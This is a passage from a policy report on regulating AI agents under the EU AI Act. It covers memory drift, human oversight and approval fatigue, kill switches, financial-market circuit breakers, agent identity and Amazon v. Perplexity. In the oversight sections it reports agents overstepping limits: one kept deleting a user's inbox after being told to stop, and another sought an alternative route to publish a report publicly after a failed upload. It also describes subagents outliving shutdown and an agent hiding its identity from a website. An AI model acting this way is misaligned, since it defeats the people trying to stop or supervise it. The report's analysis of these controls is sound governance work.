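Memory is the most difficult case. Nannini and colleagues distinguish behaviour that the provider anticipated and tested, such as choosing from a documented list of tools, from learning that alters the model after release. Their third group, emergent drift, includes memory that builds up across sessions, unexpected uses of tools and strategies for avoiding oversight. The exemption for planned learning suits a formula that the firm retrains each month on the same kind of data, but it fits free-text notes less well because nobody can list them in advance.

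The firm could plan limits on the notes instead of the notes themselves. It could specify what the agent may store, delete each note after 30 days, and test the agent with many different sets of notes. CERRE reads the exemption in roughly this way. It says learning can fall outside the definition if the provider anticipated and assessed it and it stays within the limits of the risk assessment. On that reading, the exemption would cover notes about interview times but not notes about salaries.

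Nannini and colleagues consider the mismatch between EU product law and agents' changing memory the deepest structural tension in the current framework. The European Commission's general guide to product rules treats changed software as a new product if three conditions hold: the update alters the product's function or performance in an unforeseen way, the risk rises, and someone supplies the modified product. When an agent's memory changes, there may be no update and no new supply. The AI Act removes part of this mismatch, since Article 43(4) applies even if the current customer keeps the system, but memory still changes note by note rather than through a distinct update.

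Guidelines could at least settle the common cases. CERRE recommends lists of changes that do and do not count, like those regulators already provide for software in medical devices. It would group changes by whether they occur in the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards, or the way people supervise the agent. Connecting a new tool and rewriting the agent's standing instructions would both be changes to the surrounding system. The Commission is still preparing its guidelines, so for now the software firm has to decide for itself whether a change counts and record its reasons.

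### Can a drifting agent comply with the Act?

Nannini and colleagues argue that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot comply. A provider that cannot tell when its agent leaves the assessed range of behaviour cannot, in their view, meet the requirements on logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and monitoring. They describe this as the current legal position rather than a future risk.

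The paper's timing is wrong because the Digital Omnibus has since postponed the high-risk duties, which were four months away when the paper appeared in April 2026. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, shortly before the duties would have applied, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), a page from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The software firm therefore doesn't have to meet these requirements yet, whether or not it can trace its agent's drift. Other laws, such as data protection law, already apply.

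From December 2027 the argument will be much stronger, but "untraceable" can mean two things. If the firm would not notice that unauthorised calls had doubled, it can hardly claim to monitor the agent's compliance, and Nannini and colleagues are right. If the firm notices the 20 calls and blocks them but cannot work out why the model made them, it still has a reasonable case for compliance. The Act allows some remaining risk and requires monitoring in proportion to that risk, not a full explanation of every output.

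The minimum that Nannini and colleagues describe is compatible with this. A provider would save versions of the agent's tools, memory and permissions, compare its behaviour with the original assessment, set thresholds that trigger reassessment, and have a written procedure for deciding whether a change is substantial. These steps don't require understanding the model's internal workings. A provider can also design the agent to drift less, by clearing its memory after each run and keeping the same version of the model. This would lose some useful information, but a hiring agent can work without information about last month's applicants.

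The same authors are more pessimistic about agents that work together. They write in a footnote that providers cannot currently obtain methods to demonstrate conformity for drift in multi-agent systems, because none have been published. If the Act demanded validated methods for every interaction, no high-risk multi-agent system could comply. That would be a strange reading of a law that requires analysis of interactions only "where relevant" and measures in proportion to the risk. Regulators are more likely to ask whether a provider used the best methods available, though no court has confirmed this.

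### Missing standards and shared tests

Harmonised standards were supposed to settle such questions. The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, will translate Article 9 into specific steps. According to Nannini and colleagues, providers following it will have to consider a system's autonomy and adaptiveness when they identify risks. In early 2026 it was still a confidential working draft, and the European standards bodies aimed to finish the most advanced drafts by the end of the year.

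Companies get legal certainty from a published standard only after the EU has accepted it and listed it in its Official Journal. Nannini and colleagues expect this to take 6 to 12 months after publication for a parallel set of cybersecurity standards. A similar delay could leave firms with very little time before December 2027. Nannini and colleagues also cite a prediction by The Future Society, a think tank, that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

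Until then, providers can test against the Act's general requirements, but two firms may test so differently that nobody can compare their results. Nugteren therefore proposes shared test environments, often called sandboxes, in which several providers connect their agents and observe what happens. She would run pilots before writing the standards. This seems the right order, since a standard written today would have to specify methods that hardly anyone has tried.

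A marketplace operator could run such an environment for the umbrella market. Each firm would connect its agent through the usual protocol, without revealing its model or instructions. The operator would send all 50 agents a forecast of rain and record how much stock they reserved. It could then repeat the test with 10 agents, with 30, and with a cap on reservations. The operator would avoid testing most of the 19,600 groups of three, because these tests examine how the agents behave as a crowd.

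The firms might refuse to take part. A competitor could learn a purchasing agent's bargaining habits from its messages, and a firm whose agent performs badly would not want its customers to know. Simulated companies may also behave differently from real ones. Article 9 allows tests under real-world conditions, and CERRE notes that Article 60 sets rules for such tests of high-risk systems. Other systems, such as purchasing agents, seem to have no equivalent route.

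### Who has time to do the checking?

Logging 10,000 runs a month costs little, but reading them all takes a lot of staff time. At six minutes per run, it would take 1,000 hours a month, or about six full-time employees. Reading a sample of 200 runs would take 20 hours, but if one run in 1,000 contains an unauthorised call, the sample has only an 18% chance of including at least one such run. Human sampling is better suited to finding common problems that nobody thought to count, such as a rude tone in rejection letters.

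Researchers face the same bottleneck. Jones and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge the code because paying experts to label 12,000 outputs would have been too expensive. They did not test GPT-4 itself, so that it would not judge its own work. A software firm that uses an AI reviewer should likewise keep it from reviewing its own code, and have people check some of its verdicts. Nannini and colleagues warn that AI judges have known biases, and that evaluation methods become even less reliable when several agents interact.

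Full reassessments are the larger expense, especially if a firm changes its agent every week. CERRE explains that under the EU's general guide to product rules, a provider need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect. This helps more when the firm changes the calendar tool than when it switches to a new model, which can affect everything the agent does. A firm that has to repeat all its tests for each new model may delay updates, including ones that make the agent safer.

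For recruitment systems, the provider assesses itself, so it doesn't have to wait for an outside body. But its own staff then decide whether 20 unauthorised calls are acceptable, and the company would lose sales if it withdrew the agent. Regulators can check only some of these decisions. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that intermittent oversight does not give authorities the tools to supervise agents effectively. In 2025 the chairs of the Code's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200, according to the Future of Life Institute. Those staff would cover the whole EU, where thousands of firms may eventually sell agents.

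### Widening permissions as evidence accumulates

A firm can reduce the burden by starting with an agent that can do very little. The Code of Practice lists gradually expanding access to a model, based on evidence from monitoring, as one possible safety measure. Under this approach, the purchasing agent might only draft orders in the first month, then place orders of up to €500, and later of up to €5,000. The assessors can concentrate on each new permission instead of trying to foresee everything before release.

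Statistics give a rough idea of how long each stage should last. If an agent completes n independent runs without a failure, the firm can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean runs, the rate is probably below one in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000. A shop that places 100 orders a month would need two and a half years to reach 3,000 runs. The software firm could pool results from many shops, although their suppliers and settings differ.

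Good behaviour with small orders also provides only limited evidence of how an agent will handle large ones. A supplier has little reason to design a sales agent that exploits a €500 limit, but much more reason once the limit is €50,000. Changing the model makes earlier evidence less relevant. The agent's permissions should therefore shrink automatically when the firm changes the model or when failures exceed a set threshold, and grow again only with new evidence.

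This approach has a legal advantage for high-risk agents. If the provider describes and assesses each stage in the first conformity assessment, moving to the next stage is a planned change and should not count as a substantial modification. The provider must actually have assessed the later stages, so a general promise to add "further tools as appropriate" would not be enough.

The approach works less well for risks that arise when many agents act at once. All 50 purchasing agents could earn wider permissions through thousands of faultless orders and still empty the market on the first wet morning, because all 50 had never reserved stock at the same time. To prevent that, the marketplace would have to limit total reservations and raise the limit gradually, based on evidence of how the agents behave as a group.

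## How can people supervise and stop agents that act faster than they can follow?

People cannot check every action of a fast agent, so supervision has to rest mostly on limits set in advance, with human approval kept for the few irreversible actions. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but leaves the method largely to the companies involved. Financial markets have had fast, interacting programs for much longer, and their rules are far more specific.

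### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 binds the provider of a high-risk system, which must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must enable the people in charge of oversight to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
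- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state"

The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them in, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For the hiring agent, the software firm might build a screen that shows why an applicant ranked low, and tell the retailer to have a manager read it before any rejection goes out. These duties start in December 2027, like the others for high-risk systems.

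Nannini and colleagues point out that the phrase "appropriate and proportionate" leaves room for choice. The provider's risk assessment determines whether a person must approve an action beforehand, watch it live or review it later. Article 14 sets a required number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must each confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This requirement has exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

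### Must deployers actually supervise?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act requires too little of deployers. On their reading, the software firm must design the hiring agent for oversight and tell the retailer which measures to take, but the retailer doesn't have to carry them out. The retailer has to assign competent staff and monitor the agent, which they describe as passive observation. They find this hard to justify because the deployer is closest to the agent's actions.

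The gap is probably narrower than that. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe the oversight measures, and Article 26 requires deployers to follow those instructions. Article 26(3) also lets deployers organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which would make little sense if they could skip the measures. If the instructions require a manager to read every rejection, a retailer that sends rejections unread is arguably breaking the law.

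But vague instructions leave the retailer with a vague duty. If the software firm wrote only that a competent person must supervise the agent, the retailer could comply by putting one manager in charge of 10,000 applications. Neither article sets a minimum time for a review or a maximum number of decisions per person. Nannini and colleagues cite the legal scholar Fink's warning that an overseer in this position can become a "liability sponge", who is blamed for failures they had no realistic chance of preventing.

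### Five hours of review for each hour of work

Suppose an agent takes 600 actions an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to review each one. Reviewing an hour of the agent's actions would take 600 × 30 = 18,000 seconds, or five hours. Keeping up with the agent would therefore take five people working without a break, and ten such agents would take 50. In general, an agent that takes *a* actions an hour, at *t* seconds per review, needs *a* × *t* / 3,600 reviewers.

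A single reviewer can check 120 of the agent's 600 actions each hour. If the agent waits for approval, it runs at a fifth of its speed. If it doesn't wait, the backlog grows by 480 actions an hour and reaches 3,840 after an eight-hour day, which would take another 32 hours to review. To keep up, the reviewer could spend only six seconds on each action.

The work would also be dull. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who checks 120 an hour will see about one in a working day. Someone who approves everything without looking will be right 99.9% of the time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

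Reid and colleagues recommend that companies set a maximum review load per person. When the queue exceeds that limit, the company would have to slow the agent, pause low-priority work or add reviewers. They also suggest planting known errors among the requests and measuring how many the reviewers catch. This test would be a good addition to the hiring agent's instructions because it would show whether the manager's review works.

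### How often people approve without looking

Most of the evidence comes from programmers, whose coding agents ask permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. In an experiment, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, in each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

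Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most requests with an automated check. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a deleted file would not have mattered to them, so they may have been less careful than with their own projects. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), an independent survey of 203 developers, also found frequent approval without close review, with 64% saying they often did this for at least one type of action. Among developers who carefully read most or all of the code that their agents write, the figure was still 61%.

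Knowing about the risks did not make these developers more careful. Those who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, against 43% of the rest). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which may affect how many incidents they hear about. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more unreviewed approvals than others for six of the seven types of action. The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern.

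Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar approval requests and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative. Some requests are impossible to judge. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

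People outside the software industry do not seem to do much better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of those that went beyond the task. Some of these approvals may have been sensible. For example, 88% of this group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which most travellers would not mind. But 35% let it permanently delete an old timesheet, and just as many let it read private messages.

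People can supervise an agent by interrupting it as well as by approving its requests. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users let the agent work without step-by-step approval more often than beginners do, but they also interrupt it more often. That may be a better use of their attention, if they notice the problem in time and the agent stops when interrupted.

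### Why a stop button or a rollback can fail

An agent may not stop when its user tells it to. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent then began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued when she told it to stop. Like other limits, a reliable stop has to be outside the model, in the harness or the tools. In this case, it could have cut off the agent's access to the mailbox.

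An automatic kill switch also needs a trigger. Gardhouse and colleagues note that somebody has to foresee and specify the events that should shut the system down, which is often impossible when an agent is in an unfamiliar situation. The umbrella order would not have set off any obvious trigger, because every tool call was authorised and the price was within the limit.

A rollback returns a system to an earlier state, but it cannot undo the system's effects on the rest of the world. The retailer can restore the purchasing agent's memory from that morning, but the bank has already paid €11,600 and the supplier may have loaded the lorry. If the hiring agent wrongly rejects 300 applicants, the software firm can correct the ranking within minutes. The applicants will still have read the rejection emails, and some may have accepted other jobs.

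Reid and colleagues describe subagents that keep running unnoticed after someone shuts down the orchestrator, the agent that started them. They recommend that the orchestrator pass the shutdown signal on to its subagents, and that every subagent have a time limit in case the signal never arrives.

Between companies, there may be no such signal. Suppose the retailer halts its purchasing agent after the agent has accepted 2,000 umbrellas but before it has paid. The supplier's sales agent may keep the stock reserved and turn other buyers away. If the halt comes after payment, the supplier may have the money but no delivery address. To halt in a safe state, an agent that makes deals therefore needs a procedure for completing each open commitment, cancelling it or handing it to a person.

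Blocking a single action may not be enough either. *Let the Agent Do It?* explains that agents are designed to look for another route when a user refuses permission. They can also do this after a technical failure. At Anthropic, for example, Claude tried to put a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. The automated check blocked the attempt.

### Approving only what nobody can undo

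Most of the 600 actions an hour would probably be searches and database queries. If only 12 of them commit money or send a message to an outsider, one person can spend five minutes on each. Nannini and colleagues recommend confirmation before high-impact actions and undo functions where technically possible. While a decision is pending, the software can hold back only the steps that depend on it. The agent can go on comparing prices for raincoats while the manager considers the umbrellas.

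The request must show the facts needed to judge it. If the bank's tool had displayed "needed 2,000, in stock 400, ordering 2,000" next to the sum, the surplus of 400 would have been easy to see.

The timing of checks on an agent's authority also matters. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that lowers its procurement agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 partway through a negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A second check just before the commitment would have prevented this. Reid and colleagues also suggest a cooling-off period before a deal becomes final, but the supplier would have to accept it.

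Spending limits and narrow permissions don't depend on anyone watching the agent as it acts. If the agent had been limited to 1,600 umbrellas as well as a maximum price of €6, it couldn't have accepted either of the supplier's offers and would have had to ask the manager. Limits also have to apply to totals, because an agent with a limit of €1,000 per order can still place 50 orders.

But users may not set such limits firmly. One group in Yan's experiment set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions the system asked them about. They blocked fewer excessive actions than the people who had to decide every time. Strict default settings from the software firm would probably protect users better than leaving them to set every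 rule themselves.

People may judge a whole plan more carefully than a single step. According to Anthropic, its users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejected plans may have been safe, since a programmer can reject a plan because it is clumsy. Still, a manager who sees the plan to buy 2,000 umbrellas has a better chance of stopping it than one who sees only a series of tool calls.

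Software could also do most of the reviewing. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that testers had approved. The testers rejected only six of the commands that the check allowed. Adding human review of every command would therefore have raised the number blocked to 943 and still let 110 through. For high-risk systems, such a check can reduce the number of actions that people review, but it cannot replace human oversight, because Article 14 requires oversight by natural persons.

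### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The 2010 Flash Crash showed how fast interacting programs can move financial markets. US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published the official account that September as *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

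Prices had been falling all day because of worries about European government debt, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program targeted a selling rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

Fast trading firms bought many of the contracts and soon resold them, often to one another. This increased the trading volume, so the program sold faster, even though few buyers were keeping the contracts. In one 14-second period, the fast firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The program finished in about 20 minutes. The same company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts.

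At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system automatically paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many firms' systems had paused because prices were moving so strangely, and each pause left fewer buyers. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. Most prices had recovered by about 3 p.m., and the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 of the most extreme trades.

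Nugteren cites the crash as a case in which a single sell order set off a chain reaction although no individual system malfunctioned. The selling program did do what its settings specified, but tracing the crash to a single order is too simple, since the market was already fragile that afternoon. US authorities later prosecuted Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large orders he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but how much those orders contributed to the crash remains disputed.

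Five seconds was too short for anyone to work out what was happening. People had chosen the conditions for the pause beforehand, and software applied them. The firms that paused their own systems acted sensibly from their own point of view, but together they made the fall in share prices worse. Any plan that relies on each company stopping its own agent carries the same risk.

### The rules for automated trading

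In the EU, Delegated Regulation 2017/589 sets rules for investment firms that trade using algorithms. A firm's software must check each order against limits on price, value and volume before sending it, and must limit the number of messages the firm sends. After a set number of repeated executions, a strategy must switch off until a designated person turns it back on. Staff must monitor trading in real time and receive alerts within five seconds of the event. The firm also needs a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. Every year, it must assess its own systems and controls in a report that senior management approves.

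The kill function cancels only unexecuted orders, so the firm keeps whatever it has already bought. The regulation relies on the earlier limits to prevent losses and on the kill function to stop them from growing.

US Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires brokers that have access to an exchange or provide it to others to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, as well as orders whose price or size suggests a mistake. With narrow exceptions, a broker must manage these controls itself, so a customer's software cannot bypass them. The broker must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

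The SEC first enforced the rule against the trading firm Knight Capital. In the summer of 2012 a technician failed to copy new code to one of the firm's eight servers, and on 1 August old code on that server began sending unwanted orders. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, where it had been working correctly, but this activated the old code there too. Knight lost more than $460 million after about 45 minutes of trading, and paid a $12 million penalty in 2013.

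The US also has halts that apply to the whole stock market. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, all share trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13%, and at 20% it ends for the day. The 7% and 13% halts do not apply late in the afternoon. In 2010 the first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index. The Dow fell by only about 9% in the Flash Crash, which was not enough to trigger a market-wide halt. Regulators then lowered the thresholds, and the new ones triggered four halts in March 2020. EU law requires trading venues to be able to halt or restrict trading after a sharp price movement.

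### What carries over to agents

The controls inside a single firm carry over well, while a market-wide halt needs somebody who can impose it:

| Trading control | Equivalent for the purchasing agent | Who could apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on each order | Maximum price, quantity and daily spending | Retailer, software firm or bank |
| Switch-off after repeated executions | Pause after a set number of orders | Software firm |
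| Real-time alerts | Warning when orders depart from the usual pattern | Software firm or retailer |
| Kill function | Cancel reservations and unpaid orders, block new ones | Retailer, if suppliers accept cancellations |
| Market-wide halt | Pause reservations by all 50 purchasing agents | Marketplace operator, if there is one |

The most useful model may be the American rule for brokers, because it places the controls with a company that every order has to pass through. In the purchasing example, that company is the bank. It could enforce a daily limit that neither the agent nor the software firm can raise, and it already blocks suspicious payments. The AI Act gives the bank no role, so any such duty would have to come from payment law or a contract. The bank also handles only payments, so it could not have prevented the umbrella shortage, which arose because the 50 purchasing agents were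 reserving stock without paying for it.

A market-wide halt depends on features that exchanges have and open networks of agents lack. Trading takes place on a few venues that can stop it, and their known members have accepted rules that let the venue cancel their trades. Price and volume can be measured every second, so regulators can define an abnormal fall as a percentage. If the 50 retailers' agents find suppliers through web searches, nobody can order all of them to pause. Reid and colleagues list the lack of any authority that could enforce a shutdown among the main risks of open environments. A regulator may be able to restrict one agent or withdraw a model, but probably not in time to stop something like the umbrella shortage, which was over by noon.

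A shared marketplace is much more like a stock exchange. Its operator could pause new reservations once they exceed, say, twice the usual level for September. Reid and colleagues propose such circuit breakers, along with compulsory delays between an agent's decision and the transaction. They would keep the trigger levels secret, unlike those for US shares, so that agents cannot exploit them. But secrecy would also prevent an honest software firm from designing its agent to stay below the limit.

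Pauses also do more harm in some markets than in others. An investor who cannot sell shares for 15 minutes usually loses little, but when a hospital cannot reserve a scarce medicine, a patient may be waiting for it. A marketplace for medicines would need to exempt urgent orders from pauses, and someone would then have to stop purchasing agents from marking orders as urgent when they are not.

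## Should agents have to identify themselves and keep records?

Agents that spend money or enter someone's account should have to show which company is responsible for them, and the companies on both sides should keep records. A duty to register every agent is harder to justify. No general law in the EU, the UK or the US currently requires agents to identify themselves to each other, and the EU AI Act's logging duties will cover only high-risk systems. Some of the controls already described depend on identification. For example, a bank cannot apply a daily limit to the purchasing agent if it cannot tell the agent's payments from the manager's.

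### What an agent identifier contains

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes identifiers as part of a set of shared systems outside the agents themselves. It compares these systems to traffic lights and speed cameras, which make roads safer without changing how anyone learns to drive. At minimum, an identifier would be a unique label for an agent instance, meaning one running copy with its own user, history, tools and memory. Labelling only the product would not be enough because two copies can behave differently. For example, the copy at one branch of the retailer may have saved a note about discounts that the copy at another branch does not have.

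A full identifier for the purchasing agent might look like this:

| Part | Example | Who can vouch for it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Product name, version, name of the software firm | Software firm |
| Instance | Copy 17, started on 1 August for the northern branch | Software firm |
| Acting for | The retailer, with its company number | A body that has checked the retailer's identity |
| Permissions | Buy umbrellas for up to €12,000 until 1 September | Retailer |

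Chan and colleagues call linking an agent to a person or company "identity binding", and they stress that the link can stay confidential. A supplier dealing with the agent might learn only that it is linked to a verified company. A trusted intermediary would hold the company's name and release it if a dispute reached court, much as internet providers can hand over customers' details in a criminal investigation.

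Anyone can copy an agent's label, so the other party needs a way to check that it is genuine. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) suggests borrowing from existing internet security, such as the certificates that let a browser verify a website.

1. The software firm creates two linked keys for the instance. A private key makes digital signatures, and a public key lets others check them.
2. The retailer signs a statement of what the agent may do, which includes the instance's public key.
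3. When the agent requests a payment, its harness signs the sum, the payee and the time, and attaches the retailer's statement.
4. The bank checks both signatures. It also checks that the permission covers this payment, that nobody has withdrawn it, and that the request is not a copy of an earlier one.

The private key has to stay in the harness. If it appeared in the text the model processes, a malicious message could trick the model into revealing it.

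A valid signature proves that a request came from someone who holds the key and that nobody altered it on the way. It doesn't show whether the agent makes good decisions, so a correctly identified agent can still order far too much of something. Chan and colleagues add that attackers can steal identifiers, and that leaked activity records would show them which agents are worth targeting and which websites those agents visit.

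### One payment with and without a trail

Suppose the retailer lets its agents pay without confirmation, and €11,600 leaves its account twice within a minute, both times to the umbrella supplier. Perhaps one agent repeated its request after a connection failed, in which case the supplier should return the second payment. Perhaps the agents at two branches each placed an order, and the retailer has two valid contracts. Or perhaps a thief used the retailer's login token, the code that gives software access to an account, to order umbrellas for delivery elsewhere, in which case the bank may have to refund the money.

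When the bank receives two requests with the same valid token, it needs identifiers to tell whether they came from a repeat, two branches or a thief. Two requests from copy 17 for the same order suggest a repeat, while one each from copies 17 and 18 suggest two branches. The thief's request would fail because a stolen token is useless without the private key.

Logs can show what happened before the payment. A useful log would record each tool call and reply, the version of the agent and its model, and any approval by a person. It would show that the stock database returned 400 and that the agent still accepted an offer of 2,000. The supplier has its own log of the negotiation. Agent2Agent gives each task an identifier, so the two companies could match their entries if both kept them.

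A company might edit a log that makes it look bad. To make this harder, each entry can include a short code calculated from the entry before it, so that an edited entry no longer matches the code in the next one. The company could still recalculate the codes after an edit, so it would also need to regularly send the latest code to an outsider.

Logs also create a privacy risk. The hiring agent's log could easily become a second archive of applicants' CVs, with weaker protection than the original. Recording that the agent opened file 2231 at 10:14, without copying the contents, would usually be enough to retrace its steps.

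### What the law requires now

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support post-market monitoring, and let deployers monitor the system. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and deployers must do the same. These requirements apply to the hiring agent from December 2027. They never apply to the purchasing agent, although the retailer will have to keep the invoice under tax and accounting law.

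The Act lists specific log entries only for remote biometric identification, where the log must show, among other things, who verified each result. For other high-risk systems, the provider decides which events are relevant. A provider could reasonably consider the identity of every agent its system deals with relevant, but Article 12 doesn't mention agents' identities or give the provider a way to obtain them from agents that don't offer them.

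Article 50 requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI, but it does not require agents to identify themselves to other software. Chan and colleagues suggest that identifiers could help companies meet this duty to people.

Financial markets already have a stricter system. EU trading venues must keep records of every order for five years, and those records identify the client and any algorithm that made the investment decision. Regulators can see this information, but other traders can't. The same arrangement would suit a marketplace for umbrellas, where the operator could know which company is behind each agent without telling that company's competitors.

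### Where the standards stand

The technical components exist, but no common standard yet covers all four parts of the table. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose guidance many companies follow voluntarily, started an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. That month its cybersecurity centre also published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation, which was open for comment until April. The paper considered how to adapt existing standards such as OAuth, which lets an app use someone's account without learning the password. It concentrated on agents that organisations run on their own systems, which is the easier case because the organisation can issue the agent's credentials itself.

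OAuth tokens work less well between companies. Chan and colleagues point out that a token applies to one service, so it can't link what an agent does at a bank to what it does at a supplier, or link a subagent to the orchestrator that created it. Internet addresses are no substitute, since they change and several users can share one.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains many of the internet's basic protocols, set up a working group in 2025 on Web Bot Auth, a method for identifying agents that visit websites. The agent's operator publishes a public key and signs each request. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests in a similar way that year. A shop can therefore verify that a visit comes from OpenAI's agent, but the signature does not show whom the agent is acting for or how much it may spend. Agent2Agent's agent cards can also carry signatures, but a card describes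 a service, not a particular user's instructions to it.

Nannini and colleagues list a draft European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, and a supporting draft on AI system logging. In early 2026, prEN 18229-1 was still a confidential working draft. Both concern what a provider records about its own system. Since the EU AI Act does not require agents to identify themselves to each other, there is no obvious reason for these standards to specify how they would.

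### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main court case on whether an agent must identify itself is *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. It concerns Comet, a web browser with an optional agent that can shop for users, which the AI company Perplexity released in 2025. Judge Smith (2026) writes that when a user asks for a product on Amazon, the agent takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next.

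Browsers normally send websites a user-agent string, a short text that describes the software making the request. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would have revealed that an agent was active and allowed Amazon to block it. Smith places this choice "at the core of the dispute". Before the launch, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in its store. The two sides disagree about whether Perplexity deliberately changed the string after Amazon first blocked the agent.

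In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of intentionally evading identification and so interfering with Amazon's efforts to manage security risks. It also complained that Comet made shopping worse, for example by not offering customers the option to add a product to an existing delivery. Perplexity answered in a blog post titled "Bullying is not innovation". According to Search Engine Journal, Perplexity's position is that an agent acting for a user inherits that user's permissions.

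Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out while the case continued. According to The Fashion Law's *Court Blocks Perplexity from Accessing Amazon in Agentic AI Lawsuit*, she found that a customer's permission is not necessarily permission from Amazon. She had called the case close, and the appeals court suspended her order during the appeal.

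The main question in the appeal was who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Perplexity compared its agent to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and card number at the checkout without anyone claiming that Apple has accessed the shop's computers. Amazon replied that Safari does not choose products or navigate by itself, and that Perplexity's servers direct everything the agent does. It relied on a 2016 ruling against Power Ventures, a company that kept sending messages through Facebook users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop. Amazon launched its own shopping agents in 2025, and Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) reports that Perplexity also accused Amazon of trying to stifle AI rivals.

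On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity and lifted the order. Smith reasoned that the hacking law applies to a person who accesses a computer, and that the user accesses Amazon with the agent as a tool, while Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The court's Power Ventures ruling had not settled this question, because it assumed access. Smith also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers criminals for helping Perplexity gain access. The digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, called the decision for Perplexity "the right conclusion, as both a legal and technical matter".

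It is a convincing reading of a law against hacking, and it is consistent with contract law, which treats software as its user's tool. But the court did not decide that agents may hide what they are. Smith limited the ruling to "access" on the facts presented and left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. The result might differ for an agent that runs entirely on its maker's servers and logs in from there. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

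Amazon soon took up that suggestion. On 10 September the court refused to reconsider (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. If Amazon can prove that, the factual basis for the August ruling may change.

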